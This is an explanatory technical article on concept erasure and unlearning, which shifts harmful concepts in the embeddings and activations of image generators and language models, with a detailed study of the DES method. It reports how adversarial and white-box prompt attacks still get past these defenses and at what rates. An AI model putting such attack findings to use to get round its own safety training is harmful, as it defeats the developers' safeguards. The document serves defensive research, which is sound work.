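# Suppressing harmful concepts in the embeddings and activations of AI models

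## What it means to push a concept away inside a model

Generative AI models can produce sexual images, instructions for weapons and other material that their developers want to prevent. Older methods block certain prompts or outputs with a filter, or train the model to refuse. Newer methods change how the model represents a harmful concept internally. Inside the model, lists of numbers called vectors carry the meaning of a prompt from one part of the network to the next. The newer methods retrain the model so that its vectors for the harmful concept move to positions where they no longer lead to harmful output. Researchers who work on image generators usually call this concept erasure, while those who work on language models call it unlearning or representation engineering.

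Methods that change only a model's outward behavior leave the internal source of harmful output intact, which is the argument for intervening inside the model. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out that a model trained to refuse can still reach harmful internal states once an attacker gets past the refusal. Moving the vectors that represent harmful concepts should prevent this, though how well it works depends on where the vectors go and what else moves with them.

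### Embeddings, activations and how to compare them

A representation is any vector that a model computes for an input. An embedding is the vector that an encoder outputs for a text or an image. An activation is a vector partway through a network, at a given layer and token (a word or a piece of one). Training tends to place inputs with related meanings near one another in the vector space. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) links much of the work on language models to a stronger hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space and that adding or removing the direction strengthens or weakens the concept.

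Two measures of closeness recur. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Squared distance, $\|a-b\|^2$, adds up the squared differences between their coordinates, so it also depends on their lengths. The two measures can disagree about which vectors are closest. For example, the cosine similarity of (1, 0) is 1 with (3, 0) and 0 with (0, 1), but its squared distance is 4 to (3, 0) and only 2 to (0, 1). A loss based on cosine similarity therefore controls only a vector's direction, and its length can drift.

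### Where the vectors sit

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into a sequence of embeddings, one for each token, and a denoising network, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The denoising network works on a compressed version of the image. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) denotes the network's output by $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tau(c), t)$, which is a prediction of the noise in the unfinished image $z_t$ at step $t$, given the prompt $c$ after the text encoder $\tau$ has processed it. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network connect it to the text encoder. At each location in the unfinished image, a cross-attention layer compares the local activation with every token of the prompt, gives each token a weight, and mixes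 in information from the tokens in proportion to their weights.

A safety method can intervene at any of these places. If it changes the text encoder, the denoising network receives different embeddings and can itself stay unchanged. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) introduced DES, a method that changes the text encoder. Other methods rewrite the cross-attention layers or retrain the denoising network until its output for the harmful prompt changes.

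A language model has no separate encoder of this kind. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, write its computation in three lines:

$$h_0 = \mathrm{Emb}(y_{<t}), \qquad h_l = T_l(h_{l-1}) + h_{l-1}, \qquad o = \mathrm{FFN}(h_L)$$

The model looks up a vector for each token of the text so far, $y_{<t}$. Each layer $T_l$ then computes an adjustment and adds it to the previous layer's output. After the last layer $L$, a final step turns the result into log probabilities for the next token. Each activation belongs to one layer and one token. Llama 3 8B, which many of these studies use, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a prompt of 20 tokens produces 640 activations. Methods usually act on one or a few layers, and because each layer adds to the output of the one before, a change at a middle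 layer carries through to the end.

### The usual loss

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that fix how it computes, so as to lower a loss, a single score for how far the model is from what its trainers want. The losses in this field mostly fit one template:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{move}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$$

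The first term moves the representations of harmful examples. The second, the preservation term, keeps benign representations or outputs close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. Only some methods use the third, which makes one set of vectors statistically resemble another. Researchers choose the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by trial and error to balance the three terms.

Bui and colleagues give the common form for image generators. Let $c_e$ be the concept to erase, $c_t$ a target concept and $c_n$ a neutral one, and let $\theta'$ stand for the new weights and $\theta$ for the old:

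$$\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(\tau(c_e)) - \epsilon_{\theta}(\tau(c_t))\|^2 + \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(\tau(c_n)) - \epsilon_{\theta}(\tau(c_n))\|^2$$

The first part of the scheme makes the new model respond to the harmful concept as the old model responded to the target, and the second keeps the response to the neutral concept unchanged. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two-part scheme for language models, with a "forget-set" of texts whose content the model should forget and a "retain-set" of texts on which it should behave as before.

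### Why a pull has a destination and a push does not

The moving term can be a pull term or a push term. A pull term raises the similarity between a harmful representation $h'$ and a chosen target $t$. If it is written as a squared distance, $\|h' - t\|^2$, it reaches its minimum of zero only at $h' = t$, and its gradient shrinks as $h'$ approaches $t$. A push term lowers the similarity between a harmful representation and a reference point, which is the fixed vector, direction or set of vectors from which the loss measures. For a reference vector $h$, the obvious version is the negative squared distance, $-\|h' - h\|^2$. Doubling the distance makes this loss four times as negative, and the loss has no minimum at which training would stop.

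Simko and colleagues report that RepBend, an earlier defence for language models that pushes with distances of this sort, is hard to train because its distance terms can go to negative infinity, so whoever trains it must choose carefully when to stop. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, call such an objective "unbounded below" unless something limits the size of the update. They replace the naive loss, which drives a vector away from a point $a$, with one that draws it towards the antipodal point $-a$. Together with a penalty on large updates, this gives a problem with a single solution that they can write down directly.

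A push on cosine similarity cannot continue without limit like this, because the cosine never falls below −1, but it may still not determine exactly where the vector ends up. Zou and colleagues clip the cosine at zero, so the push stops once the harmful vector is at right angles to its old direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the vectors at right angles to a given one fill a subspace of 4,095 dimensions, and this loss term is the same for all of them. Which one the model ends up with depends on the other loss terms, the starting weights and the path training takes.

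A definite destination is not clearly better, though. Someone has to choose it, and Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed refusal, a popular choice for language models, can distort the model unnecessarily and may suppress only its surface behavior while leaving the knowledge in place. Their own antipodal target is a definite point in space but doesn't prescribe a particular reply. A definite destination gives more control over the vector, but not control over what the model then writes.

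### Why benign inputs move too

Training never moves a vector directly. It changes weights, and the same weights compute the vectors for every input. A single linear layer shows the effect exactly. Suppose the layer computes $h = Wx$, and the loss on a harmful input $x_h$ has gradient $g$ with respect to the layer's output. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, g\, x_h^\top$. For some benign input $x_b$, the output then shifts by

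$$-\eta\,(x_h \cdot x_b)\,g$$

The benign vector moves along the same line as the harmful one, by an amount that depends on how much the two inputs overlap. The benign vector stays in place only if the inputs have no overlap. A question about breast cancer screening overlaps a good deal with a request for a nude picture, while a question about bridges overlaps much less.

Bui and colleagues measured how erasing one concept from Stable Diffusion affects others. They took 25 object categories in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment), generated 500 images of each, and checked whether the object was among an image classifier's top five guesses. Then they erased one category at a time and repeated the test. After they erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, by mapping it to an empty prompt, the classifier no longer found any springers. It also recognised the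 four related breeds much less often, while the results for most other categories almost didn't change. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small housing for church bells), which the original model drew recognisably only about 60% of the time and which got worse whichever category was erased. So erasing a concept mainly damages closely related concepts, but it also damages those the model already drew unreliably.

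The preservation term is meant to counter this, and Ahn and Jung justify theirs by pointing to the entangled parameters of the text encoder. The term protects what its examples cover. Wang and colleagues go further and restrict the update to directions that benign representations hardly use, so benign vectors cannot move much whatever the moving term does. But if the harmful representations have no component in those directions either, no permitted update can change them. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) traces the failure of existing unlearning methods to this overlap between harmful and benign representations. It adds that isolating a specific fact is feasible because its representations are rare, while a tendency such as deceptiveness is harder to isolate because it draws on representations found throughout ordinary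 text.

### Kinds of reference point

Six kinds of reference point cover most of the methods, and a loss may use several at once.

- The original position is the vector that the unmodified model computes for the same harmful input. Zou and colleagues push against it.
- A concept's own vector is, for instance, the embedding of the word "nudity". A method can steer other vectors away from that direction, or move the concept's vector itself.
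- A safe example is the representation of some benign prompt or harmless related concept, and usually serves as the target of a pull.
- The empty prompt gives image generators a neutral target, since the text encoder outputs an embedding even when there is no text.
- A random vector serves as the target in RMU, an unlearning method for language models.
- A whole distribution can take the place of a single point. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, move harmful activations towards Gaussian noise.

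Bui and colleagues erased the same concepts by mapping them to seven different targets: a synonym, two related concepts, the general category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. The synonym disturbed the model least but also erased least, as expected, since changing "garbage truck" to "waste collection vehicle" barely changes the meaning. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Among the targets other than the synonym, a close relative, such as another breed of spaniel, preserved the model best in all five groups. This fits the algebra above, since a shorter move needs a smaller change in the weights.

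There is less evidence for language models, and the differences between targets look smaller. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) compares three targets for a concept's representation: another concept, Gaussian noise and a vector optimised to trigger a refusal. Noise did slightly worse than the other two, perhaps because those also give the model something else to produce. Zou and colleagues tried random targets before settling on their push and concluded that a random vector was "neither necessary nor optimal", though neither comparison shows random targets failing outright.

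### Matching whole distributions: MMD

When the reference point is a distribution, the loss needs a distance between two sets of vectors. The usual choice is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed to decide whether two samples come from the same source. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how close two points are. The Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they separate:

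$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For a set $X$ of $m$ points and a set $Y$ of $n$ points, the squared MMD is the average closeness within $X$, plus the average closeness within $Y$, minus twice the average closeness between the two:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

If the sets overlap completely, the points are as close to the other set as to their own, and the terms cancel. Gretton and colleagues show that with a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only when they are identical. Cruder kernels lack this property. For example, a polynomial kernel of degree two also gives an MMD of zero for distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in the weight of their tails.

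As an example, suppose the points lie on a line and $\sigma = 1$, so the kernel is $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$. The safe points are 0 and 1, and the unsafe points are 3 and 4. The safe set has four ordered pairs, counting each point with itself. The kernel is 1 for two of them and 0.607 for the other two, so the average is 0.803. The unsafe set has the same spacing and therefore the same average. Across the sets, the pairs 0–3, 0–4, 1–3 and 1–4 have kernel values of 0.011, 0.0003, 0.135 and 0.011, which average 0.039. The squared MMD is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.039, or about 1.53. If the unsafe points move to 0.5 and 1.5, the averages within the sets stay the same, the average across them rises to 0.743, and the squared MMD drops to about 0.12.

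MMD does not determine where each unsafe point should go. The result would be 0.12 whether the point at 3 moved to 0.5 and the point at 4 to 1.5, or the other way round. This may not matter for safety alone, but it matters if a mildly unsafe prompt should land near its own harmless version, such as a beach scene with the people clothed, rather than near a recipe. Methods based on optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, explicitly handle which points go where.

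The width $\sigma$ matters too. In the same example, suppose both unsafe points collapse onto 0.5. The squared MMD is then about 0.04, lower than for the well-spaced pair at 0.5 and 1.5, even though the two points are now identical. With a narrower kernel, $\sigma = 0.25$, the order reverses, and the squared MMD is about 1.23 for the collapsed points and 0.80 for the spaced ones. But with a narrow kernel, distant points all score close to zero, so the loss barely changes as they move. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes a common rule, which sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between all pairs of points. Rosati and colleagues combine several kernels instead.

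Some papers use a variant that leaves out each point's comparison with itself. This removes an upward bias in the estimate, but the result can be negative. For example, the points at 0.5 and 1.5 would score about −0.27.

### Ablation studies and measures

When a loss has two or three terms, a good final result is not enough to tell which of them produced it. In an ablation study, researchers remove, add or vary one component, retrain the model and measure again. If the attack success rate rises when they remove the push term, they can infer that the term helped block attacks. This inference is weaker when the terms interact, because removing one also changes the relative weight of the others. Small differences between single training runs may also be due to chance.

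Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that still produce harmful output, so lower is safer. Ahn and Jung identify harmful images with NudeNet, a nudity detector, for sexual content and Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images, for violence and other categories. For language models, a second model usually judges the replies, often to prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. These judges can err in both directions, and Simko and colleagues note that some replies the HarmBench judge counted as successful attacks broke down into a stutter and were mostly unusable. A model that outputs only static has an ASR of zero, so ASR means little without a measure of fidelity, which is how well the changed model still does its ordinary work.

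For images the two standard measures are FID and CLIP score. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) runs real and generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and compares the statistics of the resulting features. With means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$ for the real and the generated images,

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

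A lower FID is better. Like MMD, FID compares sets, so it doesn't measure whether any one picture fits its prompt, which the CLIP score does. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, trained to give matching captions and pictures similar embeddings. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a prompt and its generated image, usually multiplied by 100, and higher is better. A defended model's FID and CLIP score should be compared with those of the unmodified model. In Ahn and Jung's tests on 10,000 samples from the COCO collection of captioned photographs, the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an FID of 16.57 and a CLIP score of 26.46. Both metrics average over everyday scenes, so given how local the damage was in Bui and colleagues' experiments, a model could lose most of its ability to generate spaniels with little change in either score.

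For language models, WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with four-option multiple-choice questions, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%. A score well below that would be suspicious, because a model needs some information about the right answer to avoid it consistently. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) uses the same format to test general knowledge across 57 subjects, from law to college physics, and suppressing hazardous knowledge should leave this score unchanged. A method can do well on WMDP and poorly on ASR, or the reverse, because WMDP tests what a model can answer and ASR tests what it will produce under attack.

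## Moving unsafe prompts to safe targets in a text encoder: the DES method

Distorting Embedding Space (DES) retrains the text encoder of an image generator so that it turns sexual prompts into embeddings that produce harmless images. Ahn and Jung, who presented DES at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, leave the denoising network unchanged, and generating an image takes no longer than before. They chose the text encoder because earlier research had found that it stores distinct attributes in localised components, while the denoising network spreads a concept across many layers.

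DES mainly works by pulling the embedding of an unsafe prompt toward an unusual safe target. It starts with the safe prompt that least resembles the unsafe one, rather than the more obvious choice of a harmless version of the same scene, and then shifts the target further away from nudity.

### Choosing the target

The training data are 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences from the sexual category of CoPro, a dataset of prompts about harmful concepts. CoPro supplies a harmless partner for each unsafe sentence, but the search for a target ignores this pairing and runs through all the safe sentences. Let $u_i$ be the original encoder's vector for an unsafe prompt, $s$ its vector for any of the safe prompts, and $n$ its vector for the word "nudity". The target $t_i$ is then

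$$s_i^* = \arg\min_{s}\, \cos(u_i, s), \qquad t_i = s_i^* - \alpha\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

The first step is based on the assumption that a longer move distorts the unsafe region more thoroughly and so leaves less for an attacker to find. Ahn and Jung added the second step because they found that even the selected vectors, the safe ones least similar to the unsafe prompts, had a positive cosine similarity to "nudity". Subtracting the nudity direction, scaled by $\alpha$, makes that similarity negative.

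The resulting pairs look arbitrary. In Ahn and Jung's examples, a sentence about zebras gathering at sunset is the target for three different unsafe prompts, one of them about a student blushing at a teacher. Another unsafe prompt describes a carnival attraction with grotesque, distorted figures, and its target describes someone called Blackie asleep on a couch. Most people would not consider either the student prompt or the carnival prompt sexual. Because the method moves every prompt labelled unsafe to a distant target, a benign prompt labelled unsafe by mistake loses most of its meaning.

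### The geometry in two dimensions

For example, suppose the selected safe vector is (1, 0) and the nudity direction is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the subtraction gives the target (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.7, −0.4). The target's dot product with the nudity direction is 0.10 and its length is about 0.81, so the cosine similarity falls to about 0.12.

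| α | Target | Cosine similarity to nudity | Cosine similarity to the safe vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | (0.7, −0.4) | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 1 | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.87 | −0.12 |

At $\alpha = 2$, the target points strongly away from nudity but no longer resembles the safe prompt. Its direction may not correspond to any sentence, and the denoising network never learned what image to generate for it. Ahn and Jung give this as their reason for limiting $\alpha$.

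For a safe vector of length $\ell$ whose cosine similarity to nudity is $c$, the general formula is

$$\cos(t, n) = \frac{\ell c - \alpha}{\sqrt{\ell^2 - 2\alpha \ell c + \alpha^2}}$$

The similarity reaches zero at $\alpha = \ell c$ and approaches −1 as $\alpha$ grows. Only the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\ell$ matters, so whether the default $\alpha = 200$ is large depends on the length of the encoder's vectors. A large $\alpha$ also makes the choice of safe vector less important. For example, the safe vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but after subtraction with $\alpha = 2$ the two targets have a similarity of 0.998. In the limit, the targets for all unsafe prompts point in the direction opposite to nudity.

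### The three losses

Training starts from a copy of the original encoder. A tilde marks vectors from the encoder in training, and $B$ is the number of examples in a batch. The unsafe loss is a pull term that turns each unsafe vector towards its target:

$$\mathcal{L}_u = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl(1 - \cos(\tilde u_i, t_i)\bigr)$$

The safe loss is the preservation term. It has two halves, and the second compares the original safe vector with a version of the current one to which the nudity direction has been added back:

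$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Bigl[\bigl(1 - \cos(\tilde s_i, s_i)\bigr) + \bigl(1 - \cos(\tilde s_i', s_i)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \tilde s_i' = \tilde s_i + \alpha\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

The second half, which Ahn and Jung call a loss adjustment, is meant to hold clearly safe prompts firmly in place while letting prompts near nudity move. Adding the nudity direction to a vector turns it less if it already points partly that way. In the two-dimensional example with $\alpha = 0.5$, before training, a safe vector with a similarity to nudity of 0.6 contributes 0.044 to this half of the loss, while one at right angles to nudity contributes 0.106.

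The second half of the formula also pushes safe vectors away from nudity, even though it is part of the preservation loss. It reaches zero when $\tilde s_i$ is a positive multiple of $s_i - \alpha n/\|n\|$, the same recipe as for the unsafe targets, so leaving a safe vector unchanged does not minimize it. The first half limits this movement. For a safe vector of length 1 at right angles to nudity, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and the length fixed, the two halves together are lowest when the vector has turned about 13 degrees away from nudity.

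The third loss deals with the word "nudity" itself, since some attacks exploit the encoder's vector for it. It pulls that vector towards $e_0$, the original encoder's embedding of the empty prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_n = 1 - \cos(\tilde n, e_0)$$

This does not interfere with the targets, because those use the nudity vector from the original encoder, which stays fixed. A single weight $\lambda$ balances the losses:

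$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_s + (1-\lambda)(\mathcal{L}_u + \mathcal{L}_n)$$

With the default $\lambda = 0.3$, the unsafe and neutralisation losses each have a weight of 0.7. Training makes two passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 108 updates. It takes 90 seconds for the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Ahn and Jung tested the model on four published sets of adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn, the strongest earlier method on average, also changes the text encoder, but it trains on attack prompts that it optimises at the same time.

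| | Undefended | AdvUnlearn | DES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, ASR | 45.16% | 1.61% | 0.00% |
| MMA-Diffusion, ASR | 73.93% | 2.10% | 0.40% |
| Ring-A-Bell, ASR | 98.13% | 0.93% | 0.93% |
| P4D, ASR | 94.93% | 1.10% | 0.74% |
| Average ASR | 78.04% | 1.44% | 0.52% |
| FID | 16.57 | 18.94 | 15.44 |
| CLIP score | 26.46 | 23.82 | 25.52 |

DES also did well on I2P, a collection of user-written prompts that often lead image generators to produce inappropriate pictures. NudeNet found 851 exposed body parts in the undefended model's images and 16 in the images made with DES. Of those 16, 15 were feet, bellies or armpits.

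DES trains on ordinary sentences, yet it also protects against adversarial prompts, many of which are close to gibberish. Ahn and Jung suggest this is because both kinds of prompt occupy the same region of the embedding space, so moving one moves the other. As evidence, they show that the vectors of adversarial prompts had a positive cosine similarity to "nudity" before training and a negative one afterwards. Some prompts from SneakyPrompt and I2P did not move, but I2P includes many harmless prompts, and those from SneakyPrompt are designed to resemble safe ones.

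The difference between 1.44% and 0.52% is hard to interpret. Ahn and Jung trace the Ring-A-Bell figure of 0.93% to a single prompt, which produced a nude in the style of a painting. They report no error bars, citing the computation required. Since training takes only 90 seconds, most of that computation presumably goes into generating and scoring the images. The standard deviations in their results describe the spread across attacks, not across repeated training runs. They also chose $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ from sweeps over the same scores they report as their main results, which probably makes those results look a little better than they should.

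The large drop from 78% does not depend on such details, and two groups with competing methods have found similar drops. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, used three of the four attacks and measured an average ASR of 1.18% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DES, against 92.58% for the undefended model. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, tested the full set of I2P prompts, which covers violence, self-harm and other categories as well as sexual content. They found harmful content in 3.9% of the images generated with DES, down from 38.1% without it.

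### Attackers with access to the model

DES protects less well when the attacker can inspect the model and optimise prompts against the defended encoder itself (a white-box attack). Ahn and Jung report an average ASR of 6.47% for DES over four such attacks, compared with 75.74% for the undefended model and 7.15% for AdvUnlearn. Results varied widely between attacks. Ring-A-Bell never succeeded and MMA-Diffusion succeeded 1.82% of the time, but UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts that recover an erased concept, succeeded 18.31% of the time. The fourth attack, CCE, succeeded 5.76% of the time against DES and 4.27% against an earlier method that changes the denoising network.

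This is the pattern one would expect if DES moves the embeddings of ordinary and known adversarial prompts but leaves a few inputs that still produce the old images. The denoising network can still draw nudity as well as before, so an attacker only needs to find an embedding that produces it. The attacker can try a great many embeddings because the encoder accepts any text.

When a model edits an existing image, attackers can exploit the image as well as the text, but DES acts only on the text. In tests with MMA-Diffusion on an image-editing version of Stable Diffusion, DES reduced the average ASR from 58.20% to 20.08%. NudeNet already flagged 15.57% of the input images as unsafe, so much of the remaining ASR came from the inputs. In the hardest test, where the attacker had access to the model and altered both text and image, AdvUnlearn did better, with an ASR of 22.95% against 26.23% for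 DES. Ahn and Jung acknowledge that attacks through images need a separate defence.

### Newer image generators

Newer models have two or three text encoders instead of one. Ahn and Jung trained each encoder separately with the same settings and tested the models on the four attack sets plus I2P.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | FID before | FID after | CLIP score before | CLIP score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
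| SDXL | 45.77% | 14.18% | 19.51 | 19.54 | 26.46 | 26.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 36.13% | 22.06% | 22.30 | 22.55 | 26.37 | 26.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.61% | 14.10% | 19.61 | 19.35 | 26.66 | 26.50 |
| FLUX.1 | 51.86% | 9.47% | 26.58 | 27.05 | 25.64 | 25.61 |

Without I2P, DES lowers the average for FLUX.1 from 56.38% to 8.86%. With or without I2P, its average is far lower than that of EraseAnything, a method made for models of this type, which averages 43.23% on the four attacks. DES is much less effective on Stable Diffusion 3, where Ring-A-Bell still succeeds 38.32% of the time. On that model, SAFREE, a filtering method that needs no training, does better than DES against P4D, with 27.10% against 32.35%.

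Fidelity barely changes in any of the four models, which suggests that training moved their encoders less than it moved the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. One possible reason is that a fixed $\alpha$ of 200 subtracts proportionally more from short vectors than from long ones, so the same setting may not produce equally strong targets in every encoder. An encoder that training changed too little could also pass on the harmful meaning that the other encoders have lost. The published experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

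Later tests also found weaker protection on newer models. Farashah and colleagues measured an ASR of 24.86% for DES on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, about the same as for SAFREE. Poppi and colleagues found harmful content in 16.3% of the images that SDXL with DES generated from I2P prompts. This comparison was partly unfair because the only DES version released for one of SDXL's two encoders targets sexual content, while the test also covered violence, hate and other categories.

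### Which parts of DES do the work

The main ablation study adds the losses one at a time, on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Losses | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loss only | 0.35% | 106.34 | 9.63 |
| Unsafe and safe losses | 1.01% | 15.77 | 25.07 |
| All three | 0.52% | 15.44 | 25.52 |

The unsafe loss alone gives the lowest ASR of the three, but its CLIP score of 9.63 means that the images have almost nothing to do with their prompts, even benign ones. Adding the safe loss restores nearly all of the fidelity and raises ASR by 0.66 percentage points. This is the clearest result in the study, and variation between single training runs is very unlikely to explain it.

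The evidence for the neutralisation loss is weaker. It appears to halve the ASR and slightly improve both fidelity measures, but the differences are small enough that repeated runs might reverse them. The evidence for the adjustment inside the safe loss is weak for the same reason. Without it, Ahn and Jung measured an ASR of 1.76%, an FID of 15.65 and a CLIP score of 25.43. The change in ASR is the largest of the three in relative terms, which fits the calculation above showing that this half of the loss acts partly as a push away from nudity.

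The sweep over $\lambda$ shows how much fidelity the last few percentage points of safety cost.

| λ | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.14% | 113.38 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.38% | 58.53 | 17.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.18% | 18.77 | 24.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.52% | 15.44 | 25.52 |
| 0.4 | 1.98% | 14.96 | 26.11 |
| 0.5 | 2.55% | 14.97 | 26.13 |
| 0.6 | 9.70% | 15.23 | 26.41 |

Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the safe loss and leaves the unsafe and neutralisation losses. This combination, which the main ablation doesn't include, fails in the same way as the unsafe loss alone. As $\lambda$ increases from 0.3 to 0.5, the CLIP score recovers about two-thirds of what it lost under DES, while the ASR rises to 2.55%. Someone who cares about ordinary use might reasonably prefer $\lambda = 0.5$. The ASR should rise steadily with $\lambda$ but is higher at 0.1 than at 0.2, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

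Ahn and Jung also applied $\lambda$ to different groupings of the losses. When $\lambda$ weighted the safe and unsafe losses together, neutralisation received most of the weight. The ASR then ranged from 2.70% to 7.54%, so neutralising one word evidently cannot replace moving the unsafe prompts.

### The safe vector matters less than the subtraction

Another experiment tests the assumption that distant targets are safer. It first compares three ways of choosing the safe vector without the subtraction, then restores the subtraction for the least similar vector.

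| Target | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar safe vector | 54.13% | 17.02 | 26.32 |
| Random safe vector | 44.39% | 16.61 | 25.82 |
| Least similar safe vector | 38.50% | 17.25 | 25.75 |
| Least similar, α = 50 | 20.74% | 16.16 | 25.97 |
| Least similar, α = 100 | 9.10% | 15.72 | 26.00 |
| Least similar, α = 150 | 1.48% | 15.73 | 25.53 |
| Least similar, α = 200 | 0.52% | 15.44 | 25.52 |
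| Least similar, α = 250 | 0.43% | 15.91 | 25.22 |
| Least similar, α = 300 | 0.30% | 16.82 | 24.87 |
| Least similar, α = 350 | 0.50% | 16.77 | 24.86 |

Using the least similar safe vector instead of the most similar one lowers the ASR by about 16 percentage points and the CLIP score by 0.57. This agrees with the experiments of Bui and colleagues, in which nearby targets damaged the model less but the nearest ones also erased less. (One sentence in the appendix on DES gives the opposite order for ASR, but the measurements and the rest of the discussion agree.) The ASR is still 38.50%, which is far too high for a defence, but the subtraction removes almost all of it.

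The ablation does not test the subtraction on a nearby safe vector. If that worked equally well, the search for the least similar prompt would be unnecessary, and unsafe prompts could stay closer to their harmless versions. This is plausible for large $\alpha$, because the targets then depend little on the safe vector they started from.

The best range for $\alpha$ shifted only slightly for other concepts. Ahn and Jung trained a broader version of DES on violent and illegal content, replacing "nudity" in the neutralisation loss with "nudity, blood, politics". At $\alpha = 200$ it reduced the average ASR over six categories, such as violence and self-harm, from 30.06% to 1.88%. Image generation degraded more than it did for nudity, with an FID of 19.10 and a CLIP score of 24.90. Raising $\alpha$ to 300 lowered the ASR to 0.97% but raised the FID to 25.55, probably because the targets had moved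 too far from anything the denoising network can use.

### What happens to benign prompts

FID improved for nudity, but the CLIP score fell by almost a point. ImageReward, a score from a model trained on human preferences, also fell, from 0.155 to −0.032, though AdvUnlearn scored much lower, at −0.622.

DES lowered the CLIP score slightly more for benign prompts far from nudity than for those close to it, where the most damage would be expected. Ahn and Jung split the COCO prompts into quarters by their similarity to the nudity embedding. The score fell from 26.59 to 25.75 in the most similar quarter and from 26.26 to 25.27 in the least similar one. They conclude that DES behaves consistently across the embedding space.

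Their individual examples suggest otherwise. The CLIP score dropped from 30.34 to 22.06 for "A shirtless man in a hat making lunch" and from 28.49 to 20.45 for a prompt about a shirtless man walking down the street. Both prompts are harmless, yet each lost more than a quarter of its score. A prompt about street signs fell only from 21.47 to 20.33, but one about a school bus and a car at a railway crossing fell from 28.91 to 24.34, a drop that the nudity direction is unlikely to explain. Four prompts are too few to estimate how common such losses are, but they show that an average over a quarter of COCO can hide large changes. Structured tests published in 2026 examine such losses more systematically.

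### Nearby targets: Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP

Given a prompt for a topless woman in a garden, DES does not try to produce a picture of a clothed woman in a garden, so the result could be a picture of zebras. Several other methods do aim for a safe version of the original prompt. Safe-CLIP (2024) trains CLIP's text and image encoders on pairs of safe and unsafe examples, pulling each unsafe example towards its safe partner. SafeR-CLIP (2026) instead pulls each unsafe concept towards the nearest safe alternative, to preserve more of what the encoder has learned.

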